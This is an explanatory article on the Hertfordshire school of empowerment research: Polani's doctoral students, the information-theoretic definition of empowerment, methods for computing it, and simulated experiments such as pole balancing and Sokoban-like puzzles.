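# Daniel Polani's doctoral students and the Hertfordshire school of empowerment research

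## The people in the group and what empowerment measures

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent later senses. The agent may be an animal, a robot or a character in a simulation. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure at the University of Hertfordshire in England in 2005, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They offered it as a general answer to what an agent should do when nobody has given it a goal. Researchers now class it as an intrinsic motivation, a drive that comes from the agent's own interaction with the world rather than from an outside reward.

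The work is based in Polani's laboratory, SEPIA (Sensor Evolution, Processing, Information and Actuation), which is part of Hertfordshire's Adaptive Systems Research Group. Polani trained as a physicist in Mainz and is now professor of artificial intelligence at Hertfordshire. Nehaniv works in mathematical and evolutionary computer science, and founded the wider group with the roboticist Kerstin Dautenhahn, according to the University of Hertfordshire's *Group Members* page. Nehaniv co-wrote most of the early papers, and the university's repository lists him and Polani as co-authors of at least six of Klyubin's publications from 2004 to 2007. Sander van Dijk, who wrote *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* (2013), was one of the laboratory's doctoral students.

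### The 2005 argument for options

A designer who wants an artificial system to behave sensibly usually writes a utility function, a rule that scores each situation, and tunes it for the task. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a function that would work for different bodies and tasks without being rewritten. In biology, homeostasis, the regulation of variables such as body temperature and sugar level, comes close to this. It works by one simple mechanism throughout the living world, but the variables it regulates had to evolve separately for each group of organisms.

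In *Empowerment*, a second paper of the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv also argued that an animal cannot learn from a mistake that kills it, and that populations are often too small for deaths alone to shape good behaviour. They conjectured that a further guide may help individuals within their own lifetimes. It would have to be local, needing neither an endless history nor knowledge of the whole world, and universal, with the same form for every species.

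They arrived at such a guide by considering goals that look unrelated but all work as stores of options. A sugar-feeding bacterium does well to seek higher concentrations of sugar, because sugar gives it more time alive and so more places it can reach to reproduce. A chimpanzee gains from rank in its group because rank gives it a wider choice of mates, and a person gains from money because money lets them do more things. The board game Othello is the clearest case because one can count the options. Strategy in the game improved sharply when players discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. A player with more moves is on average better off.

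Klyubin and colleagues pointed out, though, that counting the available actions does not work as a general measure, because different actions can lead to the same result and one action can lead to different results on different occasions. A measure also depends on who judges whether two results differ. Turning a page with the left hand or the right leaves the same page showing, but the two feel different to the reader. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make one particular neuron fire, but a patient who never perceives the effect, directly or indirectly, will never know of this power. Klyubin and colleagues used only the agent's own sensors to distinguish results, so influence that the agent cannot perceive does not count.

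All this is argument by analogy. Neither paper measured anything in bacteria or chimpanzees, and the evidence in both came from simulated grid worlds. Klyubin and colleagues' slogan for the idea, "everything else being equal, keep your options open", applies only to an agent that has no better reason to prefer one situation to another.

### From the perception-action loop to a number of bits

The formal setting is the perception-action loop, in which what an agent senses affects how it acts, and its actions change the world it senses next. Klyubin and colleagues divided time into steps and described each step t with three random variables: the sensor reading Sₜ, the action Aₜ, and Rₜ, the rest of the system, including the environment and the agent's body. The reading Sₜ depends on Rₜ, and the agent chooses Aₜ based on Sₜ. Rₜ and Aₜ together determine the probabilities for Rₜ₊₁, which produces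 the next reading.

To measure influence in this loop they borrowed two quantities from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Suppose a sender transmits a signal X and a receiver gets a signal Y, which noise may have altered. The channel between them is a table of probabilities p(y|x): how likely each received signal is, given each sent one. Mutual information is the number of bits that Y reveals about X on average:

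I(X;Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂ [ p(y|x) / p(y) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of signals. If X is a fair coin toss, the mutual information is 1 bit when Y is an exact copy of X and zero when Y is the same whatever X is. Mutual information depends on both the channel and p(x), the probability that the sender transmits each signal, since someone who always sends the same signal conveys no information even over a perfect channel. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of p(x) can achieve, so it depends only on the channel.

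In empowerment the sender and the receiver are one agent at two different times. The signal sent is a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ = (Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁), and the signal received is the sensor reading after the last of them. The n-step empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

Eₙ = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), with the maximum over all distributions p(aⁿ) of action sequences

The horizon n is the span of time over which the effects of actions count. The consequences of an action usually depend on where the agent starts, so each state of the world has its own channel and empowerment. The basic version uses only the final reading, although Klyubin and colleagues noted that the whole series of readings, or the agent's memory, could replace it.

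The calculation makes sense only if the arrow from sensing to acting is removed from the loop. If someone opens an umbrella whenever clouds appear, umbrellas and later rain share plenty of mutual information, but only because the person responds to the clouds. The umbrella has no influence on the weather. Klyubin and colleagues therefore imagined an agent with "free will", whose actions do not depend on the state of the world, and asked how much of its free choice would show up in the later sensor reading. Any link that remains without the arrow must be an effect of the actions. The agent also commits to its whole sequence of actions in advance, so it cannot react along the way. Philippe Capdepuy's *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010) later brought feedback into the framework.

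### Worked examples

In a simple example, an agent on a square grid can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions, and a sensor reports its position. In open space, the five actions lead deterministically to five different cells. The agent's actions convey the most information to its sensor when all five outcomes are equally likely, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, which then have the same result as staying put. Three distinct outcomes remain, and empowerment drops to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

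With two steps there are 25 possible sequences in the open, but they lead to only 13 cells because many end in the same place. Up then left, for example, ends where left then up does. The two-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits, and Klyubin and colleagues gave the general formula for n steps as log₂(2n² + 2n + 1). Five of the 25 sequences lead back to the starting cell, while only one leads to the cell two steps north. If an agent picked sequences at random, it would end up in some cells more often than others, and its actions and final position would share only 3.54 bits of information. The maximum in the definition of empowerment, here 3.70 bits, is reached when the agent chooses sequences so that it ends up in all 13 cells equally often.

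Randomness in the world lowers the value. Suppose an agent has two actions, left and right, and the outcomes are swapped 10% of the time. If it uses both equally often, its choice starts out as 1 bit of uncertainty to anyone who has yet to see the sensor. The reading removes most of that uncertainty but leaves the question of whether a swap occurred, which is worth

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits

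so 0.53 bits get through. No other mix of the two actions does better, and 0.53 bits is the empowerment. With swaps 25% of the time it falls to 0.19 bits, and at 50% it reaches zero, because the outcome then has nothing to do with the action. If the outcomes swap every single time, the value is back at 1 bit. A control that works reliably in reverse is as good as one that works normally.

In worlds without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes within reach. Which outcomes are distinguishable depends on the agent's sensor. Klyubin and colleagues showed this by adding a box to the open grid and computing five-step empowerment with the same formula, unmodified for the box. Without the box, every cell scores log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits. A box that cannot move blocks the agent, and empowerment next to it falls as low as 5.86 bits, equivalent to 58 reachable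 cells instead of 61. If the agent can push the box, it can bring about many combinations of its own position and the box's, and its empowerment close to the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 220 combinations. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, every cell again scores 5.93 bits.

Klyubin and colleagues also mapped empowerment in a 10 × 10 maze. One-step values ranged from 1 bit, where the agent can only stay or leave by a single exit, to 2.32 bits. Over ten steps, the cells with high empowerment tended to be central, with a short average distance to the rest of the maze. The researchers pointed out that empowerment, unlike average distance, would also reflect the danger of a predator in the maze, because a dead agent's actions all have the same effect and its empowerment is therefore zero.

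### Potential influence, and how an agent uses it

Empowerment measures how much an agent could affect its sensor readings, whether or not it does. An agent with a hundred actions that all produce the same reading has zero empowerment. An agent standing still in the middle of an open grid has the full 2.32 bits. The definition doesn't include a rule for how the agent should behave, so that has to come from somewhere else.

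Klyubin and colleagues named two ways to maximise empowerment. An agent can move to the parts of the world where its empowerment is highest, or its sensors and actuators can change to suit its world. They took the second approach in their evolution experiments, but most later work on behaviour takes the first, usually in a greedy form. The agent uses a forward model, which predicts the sensor readings that will follow from its actions, to work out the state each available action would lead to. It then computes the empowerment of each of those states, moves to the one with the highest value, and repeats the process.

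Suppose such an agent starts in the corner of a large empty room with a one-step horizon. The corner scores 1.58 bits, a cell along the wall 2.00 and any cell away from the walls 2.32. The agent moves along one wall, then away from it. After that it avoids the cells along the walls but has no preference among the rest, because they all score 2.32. With a two-step horizon, the corner scores 2.58 bits, and the values keep rising until the agent is two cells clear of every wall. The horizon limits how far away a feature of the world can be and still affect the agent's next move.

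A cliff edge adds an option to the cell beside it, because the agent can distinguish falling from other outcomes. But a fall that ends the agent's ability to act leads to a state with zero empowerment, so a greedy agent may walk along the edge without ever stepping off. However, the agent cannot tell a good outcome from a bad one when both leave it alive and mobile. Tom Anthony (2017), in *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, lists this as a problem with empowerment under the heading "All States are Equal", next to the choice of horizon. On his University of Hertfordshire profile page, Polani makes a limited claim for empowerment, that it gives a robot an initial cognitive "yolk", enough to start operating in a new environment before any specialist has designed a strategy for it.

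### Students, theses and collaborators

The line of work from Klyubin to the present consists of eight Hertfordshire doctorates. In their acknowledgements, Capdepuy, van Dijk, Anthony and Malte Harder (2013), in *Information Driven Self-Organization of Agents and Agent Collectives*, all thanked Polani as their main supervisor and Nehaniv as their second. The other four have different documented ties. Klyubin wrote his papers with Polani and Nehaniv. Christoph Salge published with Polani during his doctorate, as in Salge and Polani (2011), *Digested information as an information theoretic motivation for social interaction*. Hippolyte Charvin and Faizan Rasheed are listed as doctoral students on the University of Hertfordshire's page for the group, and Charvin has also published with Polani.

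Only four of the eight theses are mainly about empowerment. Klyubin's introduced it, and Capdepuy's applied it to several agents that share a world. Anthony extended it from ranking states to choosing actions. Rasheed (2026), in *Object Empowerment*, narrowed the channel so that empowerment measures an agent's influence over one object, and used that to train simulated agents to handle tools.

Three of the others start from relevant information, the least information an agent needs about its situation to act at a given level of performance. This is information that must flow from the world into action, the opposite half of the loop from empowerment, which measures what can flow from actions to later sensing. Salge (2013), in *Information Theoretic Models of Social Interaction*, started from the observation that an agent that acts well on what it knows reveals some of that knowledge through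 its behaviour. Other agents with similar needs then have a reason to watch it, and in his simulations this was enough to produce flocking. Van Dijk asked how an agent can manage with less information, for example by using memory or splitting its decisions into layers. Harder applied relevant information to groups of agents that organise themselves into shapes, and devised a new measure of the information that two sources have in common.

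Charvin's work in *Structure and Information Parsimony* (2026) differs a little from the others' work. He studied how the symmetries of an agent's interaction with its surroundings let it use a more compact description of those surroundings.

The table gives the year the university's repository lists for each thesis. For Capdepuy, van Dijk, Harder and Anthony, that is one year later than the date on the title page.

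| Person | Role | Thesis | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Klyubin | Hertfordshire doctorate; co-author with Polani and Nehaniv | *Organization of Information Flow Through the Perception-Action Loop*, 2007 | Empowerment itself |
| Capdepuy | Polani's student | *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, 2011 | Empowerment with several agents |
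| Salge | Hertfordshire doctorate; co-author with Polani | *Information Theoretic Models of Social Interaction*, 2013 | "Digested information" in other agents' actions |
| van Dijk | Polani's student | *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, 2014 | Behaviour under limits on information |
| Harder | Polani's student | *Information Driven Self-Organization of Agents and Agent Collectives*, 2014 | Measures of self-organisation and shared information |
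| Anthony | Polani's student | *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, 2018 | Empowerment for choosing actions and strategies |
| Charvin | Hertfordshire doctorate; co-author with Polani | *Structure and Information Parsimony*, 2026 | Links between symmetry and compact description |
| Rasheed | Hertfordshire doctorate; member of the group | *Object Empowerment*, 2026 | Empowerment over objects, for tool use |

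Salge stayed at the University of Hertfordshire, whose page lists him as Reader in artificial intelligence in games. The page also lists Nicola Catenacci Volpi as a research fellow and Dari Trendafilov among the group's alumni. Stas Tiomkin has co-authored several recent papers with Polani on the university's publication list, including *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (2025), written with Polani and Salge. Tobias Jung, another co-author, had published with Polani on reinforcement learning by 2007. *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, a chapter by Polani and the information theorist Naftali Tishby, cites that paper.

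## The theory: computing empowerment and extending it

In small worlds without randomness, one can compute the empowerment of a state by counting the outcomes the agent can reach. Noise, long horizons and continuous sensor readings make this harder, so members of the Hertfordshire group developed different approximations to handle them. They also extended the theory to several agents, to the question of how little an agent needs to know, and most recently to agents that react to events along the way.

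### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

When outcomes are partly random, finding the capacity means searching for the mix of action sequences that gets the most information through to the sensor. For discrete worlds the group uses an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It starts by giving every sequence the same probability, and uses the forward model to work out p(s), how often each sensor reading s would then occur. Next it scores each sequence a by how much its outcomes stand out from that average:

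d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [ p(s|a) / p(s) ]

The sum runs over all readings. The algorithm multiplies each sequence's probability by 2 to the power d(a), rescales the results to add up to one, and repeats the process with the new probabilities. This shifts probability from sequences that duplicate each other to those with distinctive outcomes. The probability-weighted average of d(a) is the current estimate of empowerment, and the algorithm stops when this estimate barely changes from one round to the next.

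*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example that shows why it matters to search for the best mix of actions. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If it uses them all equally often, the outcome is nearly always the same, so actions and outcome share only 0.08 bits of information. In the first round of Blahut-Arimoto, the last action gets a score of log₂ 100 = 6.64 and each of the others gets 0.01. After rescaling, the last action has half the probability and the other 99 share the rest. This is already the best mix, and it yields 1 bit, the correct value for an agent with two distinct choices. One round is always enough when there is no randomness, but noisy channels usually need many.

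The difficulty is the number of sequences. An agent with k actions has kⁿ sequences of n steps, so five actions give about 9.8 million sequences over ten steps and 30.5 billion over 15. Most of these sequences are redundant. On the open grid, the ten-step sequences end in only 221 different cells.

### Impoverished empowerment

Anthony's answer, developed with Polani and Nehaniv, was to throw most of the sequences away early. They doubted that any animal could survey the full list, and called their method "impoverished empowerment" because the agent works with a reduced repertoire. It has four steps:

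1. List all sequences of a few steps, typically fewer than six, and compute the mix that achieves capacity.
2. Sort the sequences into a fixed number of groups with similar outcomes. The tool for this is the information bottleneck, a method that compresses one variable while preserving as much information as possible about another. The number of groups reflects a limit on the agent's "bandwidth", so that 4 bits allow 16 groups.
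3. From each group, keep the sequence that belongs to it most clearly and contributes most to empowerment.
4. Extend each of these with every possible short sequence, starting from the place where it ends, and return to step 2.

The extension works because what an agent can do from a state doesn't depend on how it got there. In Anthony's main example, an agent with four actions builds 15-step sequences in three stages of five steps, keeping 16 sequences at each stage. The first stage examines 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences and the other two examine 16 × 1,024 each, or 33,792 in all. There are 4¹⁵, or about 1.07 billion, possible 15-step sequences.

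The method no longer gives an accurate value for the state. Anthony and his co-authors said they were picking out desirable patterns of action instead of computing how desirable states are. The selection is also biased. Without noise, a sequence contributes less the more other sequences end in the same place, so a tight limit on the repertoire favours sequences that are the only route to their end point. These lead to the edges of the territory, leaving the middle unrepresented. Several of the selected sequences may also end close together, which wastes part of the repertoire. Adding a little noise helped because it makes neighbouring end points easy to confuse, so the method favours sequences that end far apart. Anthony did not want to rely on artificial noise, and in later work he looked for a direct way to measure whether two sequences amount to the same strategy.

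### Sampling in continuous worlds

Positions, speeds and motor forces are real numbers, so an agent that could choose actions and sense their results with perfect precision could send itself unlimited information in one step, and its empowerment would be infinite. Only noise keeps the value finite, so any method for continuous worlds has to assume some noise.

The obvious approach is to divide the range of readings into bins and treat the world as discrete. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) pointed out in *Empowerment – An Introduction* that this can create false differences in empowerment. Suppose an agent can move 0.2 to the left or right along a line, and the bins round its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.0, both moves end in the same bin and empowerment is zero. From 1.5, they end in different bins and empowerment is 1 bit, although the line is the same everywhere. Very fine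 bins cause a different problem when there are few samples to fill them. Each action then seems to have its own outcome, so every state gets the maximum empowerment.

Jung and colleagues kept a finite list of action sequences but let the readings vary continuously instead of sorting them into bins, with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) spread of outcomes for each sequence. Blahut-Arimoto runs as before, except that the sum in the score d(a) becomes an integral over all possible readings, which is hard to evaluate. They estimated it by Monte Carlo sampling. For each sequence, they drew random outcomes, calculated how many times more likely each outcome was under that sequence than under the current mix, and averaged the logarithms of these ratios.

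Their agent also had to learn its forward model from experience. They used Gaussian-process regression, which fits smooth functions to observed examples and gives each prediction a mean and a variance. They trained a separate model for every pair of action and state coordinate to predict how much that coordinate would change in one step, so a system with four coordinates and two actions needs eight models. To predict several steps ahead, they fed the mean of each prediction into the next and ignored its variance. This tends to understate the spread of the final outcomes, which makes them look easier to tell apart than they are. Jung and colleagues considered the error negligible over the three or five steps they typically used.

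A learned model adds another ambiguity. Salge, Glackin and Polani noted that an agent that is very uncertain about a state will give it a low empowerment value, whether the state is truly random or the agent just hasn't learned how it works.

Sampling can handle complicated, nonlinear dynamics, but it's slow. The work in each round grows with the square of the number of action sequences, because the algorithm compares every sampled outcome with every sequence. With three actions, going from three steps to five multiplies the number of sequences by nine and the work by 81. All the applications in the paper had to run offline, so Salge, Glackin and Polani ruled the method out for robots.

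### The Gaussian channel and water-filling

Salge, Glackin and Polani got a much faster method by assuming more. Close to a given state, they treated the sensor readings as a linear function of the actions plus Gaussian noise:

S = TA + Z

Here A is a list of motor values, the matrix T gives the effect of each motor value on each sensor, and Z is the noise. Communication engineers had already solved this problem for links with several inputs and outputs. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation, splits the channel into independent modes. Each mode is a combination of motor values that affects only one combination of sensor values. If the noise differs between sensors or is correlated, a change of coordinates first makes it equal and uncorrelated.

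The method also needs a limit on the strength of the actions, since an agent with unlimited force could drown out any noise. Salge, Glackin and Polani capped the average power, the mean square of the motor values, at some total P. Empowerment is then

E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ), where the powers Pᵢ add up to P

The noise in each mode has variance 1, and mode i multiplies the signal's power by a gain gᵢ.

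The best division of power follows a rule known as water-filling. Imagine a tank whose floor has height 1/gᵢ under mode i, so that strong modes have a low floor. Water poured into the tank settles at one level, and its depth over each mode is the power that mode should get. With gains of 4 and 1, the floors are at 0.25 and 1. If the total power is 1, the first 0.75 goes to the strong mode and brings the water up to the floor of the weak one. The remaining 0.25 splits evenly, for final powers of 0.875 and 0.125. The capacity is

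½ log₂(1 + 4 × 0.875) + ½ log₂(1 + 0.125) = 1.085 + 0.085 = 1.17 bits

Putting all the power into the strong mode would have given 1.16 bits, so the weak mode adds very little here. If the total power were below 0.75, the weak mode would receive none.

The slowest part of the calculation is the matrix decomposition, which is quick for a system with few sensors and motors. But the method can't represent effects that are locally nonlinear. For example, an agent standing just short of a box it could push is about to gain a new set of outcomes. The linear approximation blurs such changes, and detecting them is one of empowerment's main attractions.

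The power limit is also a new parameter, and it can reverse the ranking of states. At a total power of 1, a state with one mode of gain 4 has an empowerment of 1.16 bits, and a state with two modes of gain 2 has 1.00. At a total power of 4, the values are 2.04 and 2.32, so an agent that maximises empowerment would now prefer the second state. Salge, Glackin and Polani found such reversals in their model of a pendulum. They also questioned whether a cap on average power suits robots, whose motors usually have hard upper and lower limits, but knew of no way to compute the capacity directly under such limits.

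More than a decade later, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024) wrote that the difficulty of calculating empowerment had so far limited its maximisation to simple cases. Their paper, *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, provided another efficient algorithm.

### Several agents on one channel

When agents share a world, one agent's actions can interfere with the effects of another's. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-action loops of multiple agents*, modelled this as a multiple-access channel, the kind that connects several phones to one mast. Two agents choose actions A and B at the same time, and these jointly determine the probabilities p(r|a,b) of the next state of the world, R. Anything the agents sense afterwards comes through R, so the amount of information their actions can put into R limits the empowerment of both.

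Capdepuy and colleagues compared the total capacity, which is the largest value of I(A,B;R) when the agents choose their actions independently, with the joint capacity, which is the largest value when they can coordinate freely. The ordinary Blahut-Arimoto algorithm computes the joint capacity. For the total capacity, Capdepuy used a variant by Rezaeian and Grant that updates one agent's action distribution at a time.

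Suppose each agent presses a red or a green button. A lamp shows the colour they pressed if they agree, and a random colour if they don't. Agents that choose independently can send at most half a bit to the lamp. If they always press the same button, they control the lamp completely, which gives a capacity of 1 bit. Capdepuy and colleagues examined about 1.5 million channels with two actions per agent and four outcomes, and found none where coordination more than doubled the capacity. Capdepuy conjectured that this is a general limit for such channels but could not prove it.

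Agents can coordinate only if they have something in common to go by, such as a shared past. If both choose their button by the same coin toss, the lamp displays the result of the toss, and anyone who saw the coin learns nothing new from the lamp. Capdepuy and colleagues proved more generally that, in their model, coordinated agents can't transmit more than the total capacity after subtracting what was already in the common signal. So coordination increases what the agents control as a pair without increasing the original information they send. It can also let them take turns, so that each acts at its full rate while the other doesn't interfere.

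In most channels, the gain in capacity was no larger than the coordination it required, measured as I(A;B). One exception is a lamp that shows a third colour, blue, whenever the agents disagree. If the agents act independently, blue appears half the time and the channel carries 1.5 bits. If they agree slightly more often, all three colours become equally likely and the capacity rises to log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. The gain of 0.085 bits requires only 0.082 bits of coordination, a result the researchers could not fully explain.

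Small changes to the agents' bodies can determine whether coordination matters. Capdepuy and colleagues put two agents on a row of cells, where they cannot occupy the same cell. If the agents can only step left or right, the capacity is 2 bits at every distance tested, and coordination adds nothing. If they can also stay put, neighbours have 2.5 bits without coordination and 2.58 with it. With one empty cell between them, they have 2.92 bits without coordination and 3 with it. With two empty cells, they can't collide and have 3.17 bits either way. The researchers inferred that agents seeking empowerment should tend either to coordinate or to move to where they don't interfere with each other. But the model covers a single step from a fixed starting position, and the agents see everything, so it doesn't show how they would set up a common signal.

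### How little an agent needs to know

Relevant information is the smallest mutual information I(S;A) between situation and action among all policies (rules for choosing actions) that reach a given average performance.

If an agent on a line of cells has its goal at the right-hand end, it can always step right, so its relevant information is zero however long the line is. If the goal is in the middle and the agent is equally likely to start on either side, it needs 1 bit to know which way to go. If it only has to step in the correct direction 90% of the time, it needs 0.53 bits.

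Van Dijk's thesis applied this trade-off to the organisation of behaviour. An agent that wants to reach a distant part of a building only needs to know at first which door leads out of the room. The same door serves many destinations, so the agent can leave the details until later. This is a reason to split decisions into layers, with one layer picking a subgoal such as a door and another picking the steps towards it.

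Harder's thesis dealt with the information in whole groups. Multi-information is one way to measure how organised a group has become. It is the sum of the members' separate uncertainties minus the uncertainty of the group as a whole. Ten agents that each toss their own fair coin have a multi-information of zero. If nine copy the tenth, their separate uncertainties still add up to 10 bits, but the group's uncertainty is only 1 bit, so the multi-information is 9 bits. A rise in multi-information over time is a sign of self-organisation.

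Harder's measure of shared information addresses a gap in Shannon's theory. Two sources may provide the same information about a target, or they may be informative only in combination. For example, if a lamp lights up when two random button presses differ, neither press alone gives any information about the lamp. Capdepuy had used a single number for both effects, positive for combination and negative for duplication, so they could cancel out. Harder's measure isolates the duplicated part. It takes what one source implies about the target, finds the closest match that can be built from what the other source implies, and counts the information that match preserves. It then does the same in reverse and keeps the smaller result. If the target is a record of two independent coin tosses, each coin provides 1 bit, but the measure correctly gives zero because the bits are about different things.

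Charvin asked what structure an agent finds when it must limit the information it uses. *An Informational Parsimony Perspective on Probabilistic Symmetries* (Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani, 2026) starts from earlier claims that learners that limit information in this way pick out invariances, features that stay the same when something else changes. For example, if turning a dial left or right by the same angle always has the same effect, an agent can remember only the angle and predict the effect just as well. Swapping left and right is a symmetry, and the agent exploits it by forgetting the direction. In a seminar on the same work, *Towards Symmetry-Based Structure Extraction using Generalized Information Bottlenecks*, Charvin (2024) described exact symmetries as the case in which a compression similar to the information bottleneck preserves all the information. The 2026 paper states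 the argument in group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, and extends it to more general probabilistic symmetries. These results are mathematical, while the idea that limited resources lead agents to exploit such structure is the motivating hypothesis of Charvin's thesis.

### Process empowerment

All the methods described so far keep the original assumption that the agent follows a script, a sequence of actions fixed in advance. Salge, Glackin and Polani expected that letting the agent react to what happens would make little difference in most scenarios and would require much more computation. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) took up the exceptions in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, arguing that scripts underestimate an agent's control wherever noise can push it into situations it can't escape, or where other agents respond to what it does.

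Suppose a switch's controls are reversed half the time, and a light shows the agent when they are. A scripted agent has to choose its action before it sees the light, so the switch ends up in a random position and the agent has zero empowerment. An agent that looks at the light first can set the switch either way every time.

Process empowerment measures the influence an agent has through its choice of policy, which can respond to events along the way, instead of its choice of a fixed script. Tiomkin and colleagues stressed that it differs from the feedback capacity of ordinary communication theory. Earlier researchers had produced bounds and estimates for empowerment with feedback, while Tiomkin and colleagues defined an exact quantity and derived equations for computing it numerically. When the actions alone determine the agent's path, process empowerment equals the original empowerment.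 So far they have worked it out only for discrete environments.

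## Experiments with simulated agents, robots and people

In most of the group's experiments, an agent with no task tries to maximise its empowerment, and the researchers judge whether the resulting behaviour looks sensible. Nearly all of this work took place in simulation, and the agent usually had an exact forward model of its world.

### Evolving sensors and actions

The earliest experiments evolved the agent's body rather than its behaviour. In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an endless grid with a central source whose signal weakened with the square of the distance. The agent could stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. Its sensor had up to 20 sampling points at fixed positions around the agent and reported which point had the strongest signal.

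An evolutionary algorithm added and deleted points at random and kept the five layouts that scored highest on four-step empowerment minus a tiny penalty for each point. The researchers ran it at least ten times, for 1,000 generations each, at six starting positions. In a second experiment, they used a fixed sensor, whose 16 readings indicated the rough direction of the source, and evolved the agent's actions instead. The agent could have up to ten actions, each a jump of at most four cells along either axis.

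| Starting position (source at 0, 0) | Best evolved sensor (bits) | Best evolved actions (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4.322 | 4.000 |
| (10, 0) | 4.322 | 4.000 |
| (10, 10) | 3.907 | 4.000 |
| (20, 0) | 3.248 | 2.807 |
| (20, 10) | 2.858 | 2.807 |
| (20, 20) | 2.807 | 2.807 |

Twenty equally likely readings carry log₂ 20 = 4.322 bits, so two of the sensors reached the maximum allowed by the 20-point limit. At (20, 20), four steps hardly change the direction of the source, and the best sensor gave only 2.807 bits, equivalent to seven distinct readings.

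Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, repeated the experiment at every distance from 0 to 20 cells from the source. Up to 11 cells, the evolved points that scored highest formed a clump, which registered the agent's position relative to the source. From 12 cells onwards they formed an arc, which registered only the direction. Nobody had programmed this switch. Arcs already existed in the population at shorter distances, but they scored lower.

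The evolved actions varied more. Near the source, four actions were enough to reach the sensor's maximum of 4 bits, and many different sets did equally well. Farther out, the agent couldn't reach the other side of the source in four jumps, and it evolved only two or three actions. When Klyubin and colleagues allowed longer jumps, the agent reached 4 bits at all six positions.

Empowerment can therefore guide the design of a body without any measure of survival or success. The simulation doesn't show that living things evolved this way, since it included no competition and no penalty for using energy. A feature can also increase empowerment without being useful. Klyubin and colleagues noted that a creature living in complete darkness would keep its eyes if it could produce a flash for them to see, even if the flash was of no use to it.

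### Balancing without a goal

To study behaviour, Klyubin and colleagues used a standard control problem, a pole hinged to the top of a cart. The agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, and its sensor measured the pole's angle. It chose each push greedily to maximise its ten-step empowerment. It had the exact equations of motion but no instruction to keep the pole up.

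The agent balanced the pole. Once the pole leans past a critical angle, no sequence of ten pushes affects where it ends up, so the agent's empowerment is zero. Some states in which the pole leans to one side but is swinging back towards the vertical gave the agent up to 0.07 bits more empowerment than the upright, motionless state. The agent could not reach those states by its own pushes, so it kept the pole upright.

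Jung and colleagues tried three harder systems, again with known dynamics. The first was a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it in one go, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up speed. Looking only three steps (0.6 seconds) ahead, the agent swung the pendulum up and kept it there. Its movements nearly matched those of an optimal controller programmed with this goal.

The second system was a bicycle whose rider could shift their weight or turn the handlebars. It stayed up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles and roll speeds, and in many of the failures no rider could have prevented the fall. The third was an "acrobot", a two-part figure that hangs from a bar like a gymnast and can bend only at the hips. It swung itself up into a handstand and stayed there. Its two basic actions, full force in either direction, can't hold a handstand, so Jung and colleagues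 added a third, a ready-made balancing controller that works only close to the handstand. The agent used empowerment to get there and to choose when to use the controller.

In another test, the pendulum agent had to learn its forward model from experience. It reached steady performance after three episodes of 500 steps. The researchers also tested RMAX, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, which they gave the goal of getting the pendulum upright. RMAX took 23 to 165 episodes, and it took longer when it divided the possible states into a finer grid.

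The gap is only partly due to empowerment. The empowerment agent's model could generalise between nearby states, while RMAX had to visit almost every cell of its grid and discover where the goal was. Jung and colleagues also raised the scores of actions with uncertain effects, which gave the empowerment agent a separate incentive to explore. Once both agents had finished learning, RMAX did somewhat better at the goal it had been given.

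### Boxes and ghosts

Anthony moved on to games, using a version of the measure he called "soft-horizon empowerment". The agent considers sequences of n steps in detail and makes a rough estimate of what it could do in m further steps. As in impoverished empowerment, it keeps one sequence from each group, but it now groups sequences whose possible futures overlap.

In a game based on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a box blocks the doorway to another room. Anthony expected that most people, told only that an unknown task would follow, would think first of clearing the doorway. The agent could select two of the 256 possible four-step sequences. Over 1,000 runs with m = 3, about half of the sequences it selected pushed the box to one side and about half pushed it into the doorway.

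With two more steps of foresight (m = 5), the agent no longer cleared the doorway as human intuition would suggest. In 92.7% of cases it stood next to the box without moving it, so it could still push the box either way later. This let it reach 38 states (5.25 bits), compared with 31 (4.95 bits) if it cleared the doorway at once.

A larger puzzle had three trapped boxes, each with only one route out. Of 268 million possible 14-step sequences, just 13 fully recovered a box. The agent could keep four sequences. Over 100 runs, these included the fullest possible recovery of the first box 81% of the time, the second 43% and the third 69%. The agent found a way to recover all three in 35% of runs. This is good evidence that the method can pick out rare and useful sequences, although Anthony had designed the puzzle so that freeing a box would increase the agent's options.

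In a maze game inspired by Pac-Man, the player had to survive three ghosts, using a model of how they chased it to sample their likely positions. With m = 0, equivalent to ordinary empowerment over sequences, the ghosts caught the player easily, and a larger n didn't help, because a position where it was already caught counted as much as any other it could reach. With even one further step, the calculation took into account that being caught would leave the player with no options, and the player fled. It survived longer with each increase in m. Anthony had adjusted the difficulty to make such differences visible, since with four ghosts the player usually died too soon for a useful comparison.

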